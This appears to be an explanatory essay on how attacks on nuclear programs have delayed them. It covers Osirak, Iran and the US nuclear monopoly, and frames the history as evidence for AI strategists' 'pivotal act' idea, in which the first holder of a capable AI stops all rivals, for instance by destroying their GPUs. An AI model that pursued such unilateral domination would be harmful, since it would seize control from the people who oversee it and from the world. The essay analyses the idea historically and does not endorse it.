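# Attacks on nuclear programs as evidence of how much superiority it takes to halt a rival's technology

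## What it means to stop a weapons program, and why AI strategists ask

Counterproliferation is the use of force, sabotage or threats to stop another state from getting nuclear weapons. States have practised it since the Second World War, when the Allies raided and bombed a plant in Norway that supplied German reactor research. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The computer worm Stuxnet broke centrifuges in Iran, and air attacks on Iran's nuclear sites followed in 2025 and 2026. The attacker was usually much stronger, but the results varied widely.

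The record of attacks on nuclear programs bears on the broader question of how far ahead one party must be to stop its rivals. General superiority is a poor guide. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. To stop a rival's program, an attacker has to deprive it of enough of the specific buildings, stocks of material, designs and people it depends on.

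### What there is to attack

A fission bomb needs only a small amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear sites and material, uses a threshold for each, the amount from which it cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a bomb. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the thresholds as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in processing, so a skilled designer could use less. As solid metal, the plutonium would fill about half a litre and the uranium about a litre and a half.

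Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons. Operators remove the spent fuel, let it cool and send it to a reprocessing plant, where remote-controlled machinery behind thick shielding cuts it up, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Until then, the plutonium can't be used in a bomb. NPEC, a Washington group that studies proliferation policy, points out that the light-water reactors in ordinary civil power stations produce large amounts of spent fuel containing plutonium, which is useful to anyone who also has a reprocessing plant. NPEC doubts the belief, long a comfort to governments, that nobody could build such a plant unnoticed.

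The uranium route needs no reactor. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons use uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. Miners dig the ore, and mills refine it into an oxide. The World Nuclear Transport Institute defines conversion as the chemical process that turns this oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warm. Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235, usually with centrifuges. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next.

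A University of Vienna glossary defines highly enriched uranium as uranium with at least 20% uranium-235. A sample of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium contains about seven atoms of uranium-235. Removing 800 atoms of uranium-238 raises the share to seven in 200, or 3.5%, roughly the level in power reactor fuel. Removing another 165 raises it to seven in 35, or 20%. After that, removing only 27 more leaves seven in eight, close to the 90% used in a weapon. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but most of the work still comes before the uranium reaches 20%. An attacker who destroys the centrifuges but misses a stock enriched to that level or higher therefore leaves most of the work intact.

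The difficulty of a step in a weapons program is separate from how easily an outsider can notice it. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for Congress, considered both, along with the detectable “signatures” of each step. A reactor is hard to build and hard to hide because it takes years to construct, gives off a lot of heat and normally stands above ground. A state that bought its reactor abroad, as Iraq did from France in 1976, cannot count on buying a second. The reactor is therefore a bottleneck, a part that is hard to replace and that the program needs in order to finish. The office's *Introduction and Summary* called nuclear production plants “costly and challenging” to build and run, but added that a state might convert a research or power reactor it already had.

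Enrichment used to be hard to hide as well. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, was among the largest buildings in the world. But a centrifuge plant that could supply about one bomb a year fits in an ordinary industrial hall or a tunnel and draws modest power. A state that makes its own centrifuges can also make more in workshops that look like any other precision engineering workshop.

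Weapon design leaves even fewer traces. In the simplest design, a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. This doesn't work with plutonium because stray neutrons would start the reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle, so designers surround the plutonium with explosives that squeeze it inward all at once. A modest number of specialists can do the necessary calculations and precise tests with conventional explosives at sites that resemble ordinary munitions laboratories. Their work produces drawings and measurements that anyone can copy. The people who did the work also know things the drawings leave out, such as how to machine the metal or why the last batch of rotors failed. An attacker can kill some of these people but cannot erase what the others know.

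### Inspectors and bombers

Most efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons involve no force. Nonproliferation, in the usual sense, works through what the National Academies describe as a web of treaties, agreements, laws and guidelines, meant to prevent the misuse of civil plants and discourage dedicated weapons programs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is at the centre of this web. Member states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The safeguards are meant to verify that nobody diverts the material to explosives, according to treaty language that the UK government (2018) recited in its own agreement with the agency.

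The safeguards system grew slowly. The agency's inspectors made their first field visit in 1962, and the first comprehensive agreements under the treaty followed ten years later, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more tools for finding material that a state has not declared. By 2024 safeguards reached 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But the agency cannot compel states to act, so governments decide how to respond to what it finds. In a brochure, the IAEA describes its role as early detection, so that it can alert the world.

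Weighing the uranium in an enrichment plant during an inspection is a form of nonproliferation, while bombing the plant is counterproliferation. In practice, the two interfere with each other. A would-be attacker can learn from inspection reports where material is and how much there is, and inspectors can lose access after an attack, when the need to know what survived is greatest.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

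Almost every attack on a nuclear program is preventive, meaning that the attacker wants to stop a danger that may arise years later. A preemptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike. The usual example of preemption is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed in Sinai, although historians argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad, was preventive because the reactor had not started up and Iraq had no bomb.

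The difference between preemption and prevention has political consequences, which Patrick Sullivan, director of the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes in an essay that draws on the political scientist Scott Silverstone. Other states tend to accept preemption as self-defence, because no state has to wait for an imminent attack to happen. A preventive attacker has time to try other options, and has to explain why it did not use them. It may lose allies and frighten neutral states, and the target may decide that it needs a deterrent more than ever. Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an operation succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

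Sullivan doubts that a nuclear program offers any moment when the threat is imminent and an attacker can still act. After a successful weapon test it is too late, since a failed strike might bring nuclear retaliation. The weeks before a state has enough material for a bomb seem a better time to strike, but identifying them takes near-perfect intelligence, and a cautious government will strike earlier to be safe. If it strikes early enough, the target is a civil energy program that might never have led to a weapon. Waiting gives the attacker better evidence that a strike is needed, but it also gives the program time to grow and spread.

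### The attacker's margin

The superiority that matters for stopping a weapons program is the attacker's margin, meaning its advantage over the particular target. This margin has four parts: knowledge of the program, the ability to destroy it, the ability to keep attacking it, and the ability to withstand retaliation. It has little to do with national wealth or the size of the attacker's arsenal.

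An attacker must find a plant before it can destroy it. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition controlled the sky over Iraq but missed much of the country's uranium program because coalition planners did not know it was there. The ability to destroy a target depends on whether aircraft, missiles or malicious code can reach it, and whether they can break it if it lies under a mountain.

The other two parts come later. The rival can begin reconstitution, which means rebuilding the damaged program at the same site, at another, or by a different technical route. To stop this, the attacker has to notice the rebuilding and strike again, perhaps for decades, through changes of government and with allies who may have lost patience. The rival can also retaliate well beyond the site. In the late 1940s American bombers could have hit Soviet cities, but the Soviet army was within reach of Western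 Europe.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear infrastructure. Their results go against the view that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and states with that belief were willing to accept severe consequences. But the study covers targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about attacks on a state that could retaliate with them. A state willing to accept the consequences of one raid also may not accept those of repeated raids.

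An attacker's superiority in one capability does not readily make up for a shortage in another. The best bunker-piercing bomb is useless if the attacker doesn't know where the target is, and with perfect intelligence about a plant too deep to reach, the attacker can only judge how serious the threat is.

### Halt and delay

"Stopping" a program can mean halting it or delaying it. A halt is an end that lasts without further attacks. A delay is how much later the first weapon is built than it would have been without the attack. Because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, estimates of delay depend heavily on assumptions about it.

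South Africa clearly halted its nuclear weapons program, although nobody had bombed it. Its government dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA check its work. That experience later contributed to the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*.

Iraq after 1981 is much harder to classify. The raid kept the Osirak reactor from ever running, but it may not have slowed the weapons program. Sullivan reports that Saddam Hussein ordered a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and cites evidence that the raid led to “a nuclear weapons program where one did not previously exist.” Historians dispute that reading. If it is right, the raid may have sped up Iraq's progress toward a bomb, and Iraq was stopped only by the 1991 war, when the coalition bombed the same research centre.

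An attacker can also prevent a bomb without halting the program, by striking every few years before the program can finish one. Each strike only delays the program, but the practical result may be the same as a halt for as long as the attacker can keep striking.

### Pivotal acts

AI strategists are interested in this history because some of their plans depend on stopping everyone else. Such a feat is called a "pivotal act", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues. The entry *Pivotal act* in the online reference work Arbital defines it very broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) from arising, ideally "only temporarily". This section uses the narrower meaning in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is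 an action by the first holder of a sufficiently capable AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky expected about five other actors to reach a world-destroying capability within two years of the leader, and thought that voluntary restraint would only postpone the problem. His stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the processors on which developers train AI. He did not recommend this, but offered it as a slight overestimate of the power such an act would take. A reader's comment on another essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objected that melting the processors would not be enough unless something also prevented the manufacture of new ones. If developers could replace their processors, the act would delay them but not stop them.

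The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier asked, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whether the first project to build a superintelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Bostrom's historical comparison was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells the argument, Washington could have threatened a first strike to destroy the Soviet nuclear program, or used its monopoly to bargain for international control of the bomb. It tried a version of the bargain, and Stalin refused. More recently, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* holds that a side with a large enough lead in AI could use it to interfere with its adversaries'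 AI development. Nobody has yet tried a pivotal act, so there are no direct cases to study. Nuclear programs are the closest substitute, because governments believed that a rival's technology could decide their survival, some of them held an enormous advantage and used force, and the outcome is in many cases known.

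## How an attack turns into months or years of delay

The damage from an attack is a poor guide to the delay it causes, because the delay also depends on how much work the program had left, what other routes to a bomb it had, and how hard the state works afterwards. Satellite pictures can show much of the damage within a day, and politicians often treat that damage as a measure of the delay.

### Slack and replacement

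A weapons program consists of many tasks, and some cannot start until others finish. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, because its length sets the finishing date. Tasks off this path have slack, which is time they can lose without delaying the project. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) applies this method to a fictional state's bomb program, but begins with a smaller example in which one task takes 12 weeks and has two weeks of slack. An attack that adds six weeks to this task delays the whole project by only four, since the slack absorbs the other two. This task is the best target in the example, because attacking any task on the critical path would add just two weeks.

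The length of the delay also depends heavily on how easily the target can replace what it lost. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, 2025) quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar study of the Second World War air campaign, which found that German industry had recovered quickly. Oil plants that bombing had knocked out completely were producing again within weeks, partly because engineers took parts from badly damaged and unfinished plants. Workers also dug heavy machine tools out of the rubble and used them again.

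Specialised imports are harder to replace. In October 2024 Israel bombed twelve mixers that Iran had bought from China to make solid missile fuel. Iran's missile production fell from two a day to one a week, and Israel expected the recovery to take a year or more. Centrifuges are delicate, but Iran makes its own. Even destroying nearly all of a target may not be enough. Eisenstadt put Iran's enriched uranium in early 2025 at around twenty bombs' worth, so an attack that destroyed 90% of it would leave enough for about two.

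### A simple model

A model with invented numbers makes the effect of the target's response easier to see. Suppose a program has an amount of work W left before its first bomb, and does it at a rate of r per year. If nobody attacks, it finishes in W/r years. An attack destroys finished work L, which the program has to do again, and the state responds by multiplying its effort by k. The first bomb now takes (W + L)/(kr) years, so:

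Delay = (W + L)/(kr) − W/r

Take a program with eight units of work left that completes one unit a year, and an attack that destroys four units.

| Effort after the attack (k) | Years to redo the lost work | Years to the first bomb | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

If the state keeps its effort at the same level, the attack delays the bomb by four years. If it increases its effort by 25%, the delay falls to 1.6 years, and a 50% increase removes it. If it doubles its effort, it gets the bomb two years sooner than it would have without the attack.

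The break-even point is k = 1 + L/W, where the program's speed increases by the same proportion as the attack increased its remaining work. If the program had only two units left, the same attack would have a break-even point of 3, so the state would have to triple its effort to cancel the delay. By this arithmetic, an attacker should wait until the program is nearly finished.

The historical cases suggest the opposite. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime raids caused a modest delay, and the successful ones came well before the threat was imminent. Wartime raids caused less delay, often because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. A likely explanation is that L changes as a program grows. A young program may depend on a single reactor, while an older one may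 have buried or hidden its plants, so an attack destroys a smaller part of it.

There are also limits to k. In the fictional program that Brown and colleagues modelled, managers can spend money to shorten a task, but only down to a minimum time. After the two best-chosen disruptions, adding $100 million to a $380 million budget brought the bomb forward by only about ten weeks out of 350. A state also needs time to increase its effort. If the state in the table needed two years to recruit and train people before reaching k = 1.5, its bomb would still come about eight months late.

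### Parallel routes

The formula treats a program as one job, but many states work on more than one route to a bomb. Suppose that when the attack happens, a state is five years from a plutonium bomb and seven from a uranium bomb. Destroying the whole plutonium route delays the state's first bomb by two years, whatever the reactor cost, because the state can still finish the uranium bomb in seven. If the state also doubles its effort on uranium, it gets that bomb in three and a half years, sooner than it would have had the plutonium bomb.

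Brown and colleagues gave their fictional state three ways to enrich uranium, costing from $108 million to $318 million. At full speed these took 192, 192 and 196 weeks, so blocking any one of them would cause almost no delay. An attacker can cause more delay by disrupting a step that every route needs. In this model that step was loading the enrichment cascades, and it was a target in every attack plan the algorithm selected. Even when the state knew which two tasks the attacker would disrupt and changed its plans, it finished only eight weeks sooner than if it had noticed nothing.

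Further disruptions added less delay. The project took 260 weeks with no disruptions, 316 with one, about 350 with two, and 368 under the best plan the algorithm found for four. The study uses fictitious costs and mild disruptions such as embargoes, so these figures don't show how long a real program would take.

Military analysts call this kind of target a "critical node". Raas and Long (2006), in *Osirak Redux*, reasoned that material for the bomb is the hardest thing to get, so an attack on the plants that make it should cause the longest setback. They narrowed Iran's many sites to three that covered both the uranium and plutonium routes: uranium conversion at Isfahan, enrichment at Natanz, and the heavy-water plant and planned reactors at Arak. They left out the large power reactor at Bushehr because they thought a weapons program could do without it.

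### Repeated strikes

An attacker who relies on repeated strikes to hold a program down has to find, in time, every attempt to rebuild it. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each attempt in time, independent of the others, the chance of finding ten in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten in time, the attacker needs about a 99% chance for each one.

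Treating the rounds as independent is a strong assumption. An attacker with a well-placed spy may find every site for years, which would make the odds over ten rounds better than 35%. But the target may also get better at hiding. If the chance of success starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points each round, the attacker has only a 32% chance of succeeding in all of the first five. A single miss does not necessarily lead to a bomb, since the attacker may discover the site before the work there is complete.

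Eisenstadt, writing three months before the strikes of June 2025, expected an attack on Iran to begin a long campaign. Iran had more than half a dozen important sites, some perhaps too deep for any conventional bomb, so part of the program would probably survive. Iran would want to rebuild, out of pride and because the program gave it leverage over its enemies. A small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges, and Eisenstadt thought Iran could restore a significant enrichment capability within a year or two if it hurried. The attacker would have to slow the work between air strikes with sabotage and other covert action, and its spies would have to keep their access throughout.

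This expectation affects what counts as a successful strike. Eisenstadt gives three aims: to set the program back as far as possible, to keep the strike from growing into a wider war, and to make it easier to stop the target from rebuilding. A raid that does great damage but kills many civilians could fail at the third aim, because allies might refuse to support another raid. Eisenstadt expects less of an attacker who has to act quickly against a sudden attempt to build a bomb than of one who chooses when to strike.

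In The Iran Project's *Weighing Benefits and Costs of Military Action Against Iran* (2012), former American officials measured the effect of an attack more simply, in years of delay. They estimated that several weeks of American strikes could set Iran back by up to four years, and Israeli strikes alone by up to two. They thought the United States would have to fight an air and sea war, probably for several years, to make sure that Iran never got a bomb.

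### Why estimates disagree

To calculate the delay, an analyst has to estimate when the country would have built a bomb without the attack. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the raid on Osirak had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it caused no substantial delay. Both accept that the raid destroyed the reactor, so their disagreement is about how much the reactor would have contributed to a bomb if it had survived.

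Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year. The CIA's figure was about 1 kilogram, Iraq's own was 2, the French figure was 4 and the Israeli one was 8. At the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms, making enough for a first bomb would have taken between one year, on the Israeli estimate, and about eight, on the CIA's. Reiter also thinks that inspectors and French technicians would have noticed any attempt to make plutonium, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. If so, the raid destroyed a reactor that Iraq could not have used to make enough plutonium for a bomb anyway.

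The target's effort is almost as hard to measure. Budgets are secret, and adding staff does not speed up progress proportionately. Iraq greatly expanded its program after 1981 and still had no bomb ten years later. Some of that expansion might have happened without the raid, in which case it belongs in the counterfactual and not in k.

Published estimates often measure different things. Just Security explains that military damage assessment covers the physical damage, the loss of function at the site, and the effect on the enemy's wider system. A photograph of a collapsed roof is evidence mainly of the physical damage. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* measures damage partly by the time Iran would need to restore the program to its earlier state, which is different from the delay to the first bomb. At k = 1.5 in the table, the program needs 2.7 years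 to get back to where it was, but the bomb still arrives on its original date. Officials could therefore truthfully report either a setback of nearly three years or no delay, depending on which they measured.

Analysts also measure delay against different milestones. The Iran Project estimated in 2012 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one device in one to four months, but might need up to two more years to build a warhead that a missile could reliably deliver. An attack on the enrichment plants could therefore delay the enriched uranium by a year without delaying the warhead.

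Governments have reasons to bias their estimates too. An attacker wants credit for success. A target may play down the damage to look defiant, or exaggerate it to avoid another attack. Reiter writes that Iraq used the 1981 raid to pretend that its nuclear projects were gone. Intelligence agencies' first reports rest on little information. For Iran in 2025, claims ranged from a setback of under six months, in a leaked preliminary report described by the Council on Foreign Relations, to President Trump's "totally obliterated". The agency behind the leaked report had low confidence in it, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. The target's officials may know much more. Iran's presumably know what they moved before the bombs fell, according to an analysis from American University (2025).

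Better evidence usually comes years later, often after a defeat. The Strategic Bombing Survey could visit German factories, question the people who had run them and read captured records. Inspectors searched Iraq after the 1991 war. Reiter cites a 1997 IAEA report that found that a secret reactor project, begun after the raid, had never got beyond theoretical studies.

Scientists' testimony can provide evidence of intentions and quarrels that can't be learned from buildings, but it needs checking. Reiter used the accounts of four Iraqi nuclear scientists and of Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected. Kamal called one of the four, Khidhir Hamza, a "professional liar", and a former inspector who had written an article with Hamza came to think that Hamza exaggerated. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on further Iraqi sources and agreed with those who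 think the raid started Iraq's weapons program, but found that the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Records and witnesses can establish what Iraq did after 1981, but they can only narrow down what it would have done without the raid.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the state wanted a bomb before the attack and still wants one afterwards. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq had no weapons program to delay in 1981, so there was no original finishing date from which to measure a delay. Fear can also reduce a state's effort. If k fell to 0.5 in the example, the bomb would take 24 years. Eisenstadt writes that Iran gave up its crash weapons program some time after 2003, by which time an opposition group had exposed it and the American invasion of Iraq had raised fears that Iran would be next.

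The formula also doesn't account for what the attacked country learns. After 1981 Iraq got advice from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, on how to disperse and disguise its plants. Such lessons may not speed up the program much, but they reduce the damage from the next attack and the chance that the attacker finds the right target.

A short delay can become permanent if war or political collapse intervenes. Iraq lost the 1991 war before it could finish a bomb, and Syria fell into civil war four years after Israel destroyed its reactor. Eisenstadt credits the Israeli raids with delaying both programs long enough for such unforeseen events to intervene. If each year brought a 5% chance of an event that ends a program, a four-year delay would add about a 19% chance that the program ends before it produces a weapon. An attacker can try to improve those odds through diplomacy or pressure,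 and Eisenstadt thinks the most important question for anyone planning a strike is how to use the time gained.

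## Threatening war from a nuclear monopoly: the United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them sooner or later. They did not attack the Soviet program or tell Stalin to stop it or face war, though several people, some in high office, urged them to. These proposals were less feasible than they sounded, because the American advantage was much smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests.

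### Who proposed what

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In a January 1946 memorandum, he argued that a truly realistic United States would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons. If any other country tried, the United States would destroy its capacity to make them before it became dangerous. Groves was stating a principle, not planning an attack, and he thought the United States was too idealistic to adopt it.

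After the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the states that supported the plan to form an alliance and threaten war unless the Soviets joined and let inspectors in. He hoped Stalin would give way. But in a letter of May 1948 he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun western Europe, with terrible results, and still thought the war worth fighting. He later denied having held such views, then admitted to them in a BBC interview in 1959.

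John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb, seems to have favoured attacking without an ultimatum, judging by a remark that *Life* magazine printed in 1957, after his death. He reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The report is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what he advised while the monopoly lasted.

The best-known public calls for preventive war came in the late summer of 1950, a year after the first Soviet test. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, recounts two of them. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, even that of "instituting a war to compel cooperation". General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, then recommended a preventive war in a newspaper interview and said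 he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests" in a week. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force chief of staff removed Anderson from his post. Such a war would have come too late to prevent the first Soviet bomb, and could at most have kept the Soviet Union from building a large arsenal.

Officers also raised the subject in secret. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its definition of aggression so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed those paragraphs when they sent the report to the White House because they considered the change a political decision for the president. Truman did not make the change, and he wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

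### Plans for a war that Moscow would start

The Pentagon had plans for war with the Soviet Union, under code names such as Pincher (1946), Broiler (1947) and Trojan (1948). But Trojan's planners assumed that Soviet aggression had forced the war on the United States. American bombers would attack mainly industry, as they had in Germany and Japan. Gentile argues that the planners thought first about winning such a war and second about deterring it.

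This way of thinking made it easy to move from defence to preventive war. No defence could reliably stop bombers, so the safest course was to destroy them on the ground. Anderson had argued in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force meant for America's destruction. Under that definition, which never became official policy, an attack on the Soviet atomic program would have counted as self-defence.

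The government did not adopt Russell's idea of an ultimatum either. In early 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy. *NSC 68* noted that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements.

### Bombs, bombers and crews

In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Avey measures the American arsenal using a series that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in 1994.

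| Year | Bombs | Total explosive yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, later gave higher estimates of 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. By either count, the United States had very few bombs during the first two years of its monopoly, when the Soviet program was weakest.

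Air force officers wanted far more atomic bombs than the United States had. Groves and Norstad (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, corresponded about a study that put the minimum needed for national security at 123. Groves thought that was too many. By the *Bulletin*'s figures, the United States did not have 123 bombs until 1949.

The bombs were also hard to deliver and slow to assemble. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, all B-29s from a single group based at Roswell, New Mexico. The planes could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so they would have had to fly from bases abroad, without fighter escorts. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so that year's 50 bombs would have taken 25 days.

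General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, which controlled the atomic bombers, in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. According to figures that Avey cites, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, outside the effective radius of a Hiroshima-sized bomb. Officers studying an atomic offensive at about the same time assumed that half would fall within 3,000 feet. If the errors in LeMay's exercise followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, only about 6% of the bombs would have landed that close.

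The air force was improving quickly. The B-36, which entered service in 1948, could fly from the United States over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. But the air force had few B-36s at first, and their crews had little experience.

### What the bombing would have achieved

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the opening phase of the war plan Trojan, in which American bombers would attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The plan called for 133 bombs, more than twice the number in the *Bulletin*'s series for 1948.

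The committee worked from very favourable assumptions. It had instructions to assume that every bomb would arrive, with an accuracy of 3,000 feet, which LeMay's crews had fallen far short of. On that basis, Harmon and colleagues expected the attacks to kill up to 2.7 million people, cause another 4 million casualties and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

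They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought most Soviet citizens would take the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would fight harder. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would weaken it later. The industrial damage would not be permanent unless further attacks followed. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted these conclusions in July 1949, but described the psychological ones as informed opinion on a controversial matter. The Chiefs also thought that the sudden destruction would slow the Soviet recovery considerably.

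The Harmon committee still believed the bomb would be valuable in a war, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly and its early use would greatly reduce Allied casualties. But the committee assumed that armies would still have to finish the war. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, the Joint Chiefs made the same assumption in their next emergency war plan, Offtackle.

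The committee's estimates covered steel, oil, rubber, chemicals, aircraft, machine tools, electricity and railways, with no separate estimate for atomic plants. Trojan was a plan to cripple the Soviet economy in wartime, and any damage to the atomic program would have been largely due to luck.

### Finding the program and forecasting the bomb

The Soviet program had a bottleneck, because its first plutonium came from a single reactor in the Urals, which started up in June 1948. Destroying that reactor within the next year would probably have delayed the first Soviet bomb. The designers worked in a closed town at Sarov, east of Moscow, and much of the uranium came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

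American intelligence had no reliable map of these sites. Planners relied heavily on old maps and on German aerial photographs captured in the war. Photographs of the Soviet interior were especially scarce. In *Need to Know*, Farquhar begins the title of a chapter on American aerial reconnaissance in 1945 and 1946 with "Groping in the Dark". U-2 spy planes did not start flying over the Soviet Union until July 1956. Anderson offered no public evidence for the five "nests" he promised to destroy.

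Washington also misjudged how much time it had. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. An attacker that trusted this forecast would have seen little reason to hurry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most likely date. CIA analysts repeated both dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from it.

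### The Baruch Plan

The American government responded to the prospect of a Soviet bomb by proposing international control. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal drafted a plan in early 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the premise that the American monopoly "could not be permanent", though people disagreed about how long it would last. Under the plan, an international agency would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Any national enrichment plant would break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for.

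Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to negotiate for the United States, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

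Either order would have left one side exposed for a time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In November 1945, when Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, considered what to do with the bombs during talks, they assumed that the United States would keep making at least the explosive material.

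Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the plan as a precedent for governing AI and other powerful technologies. They reason that radical cooperation becomes more feasible when a technology threatens everyone's existence, because all sides gain so much from cooperating. In 1946 that gain was not enough to overcome the problem of who would disarm or open up first.

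The Baruch Plan would have punished only states that signed and then cheated. Advocates of force also wanted to penalize states that refused to sign, as Russell's ultimatum would have done.

### Would an ultimatum have worked?

Stalin's caution in these years is the best reason to think so. Avey lists a series of retreats. In August 1945, after Truman had refused Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go towards Hokkaido. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946, and Moscow stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits. In 1949 Stalin gave up the blockade of West Berlin rather than fight. Soviet leaders played down the bomb in public, but in private they feared an American atomic attack if war came, and they could not have bombed the United States in return.

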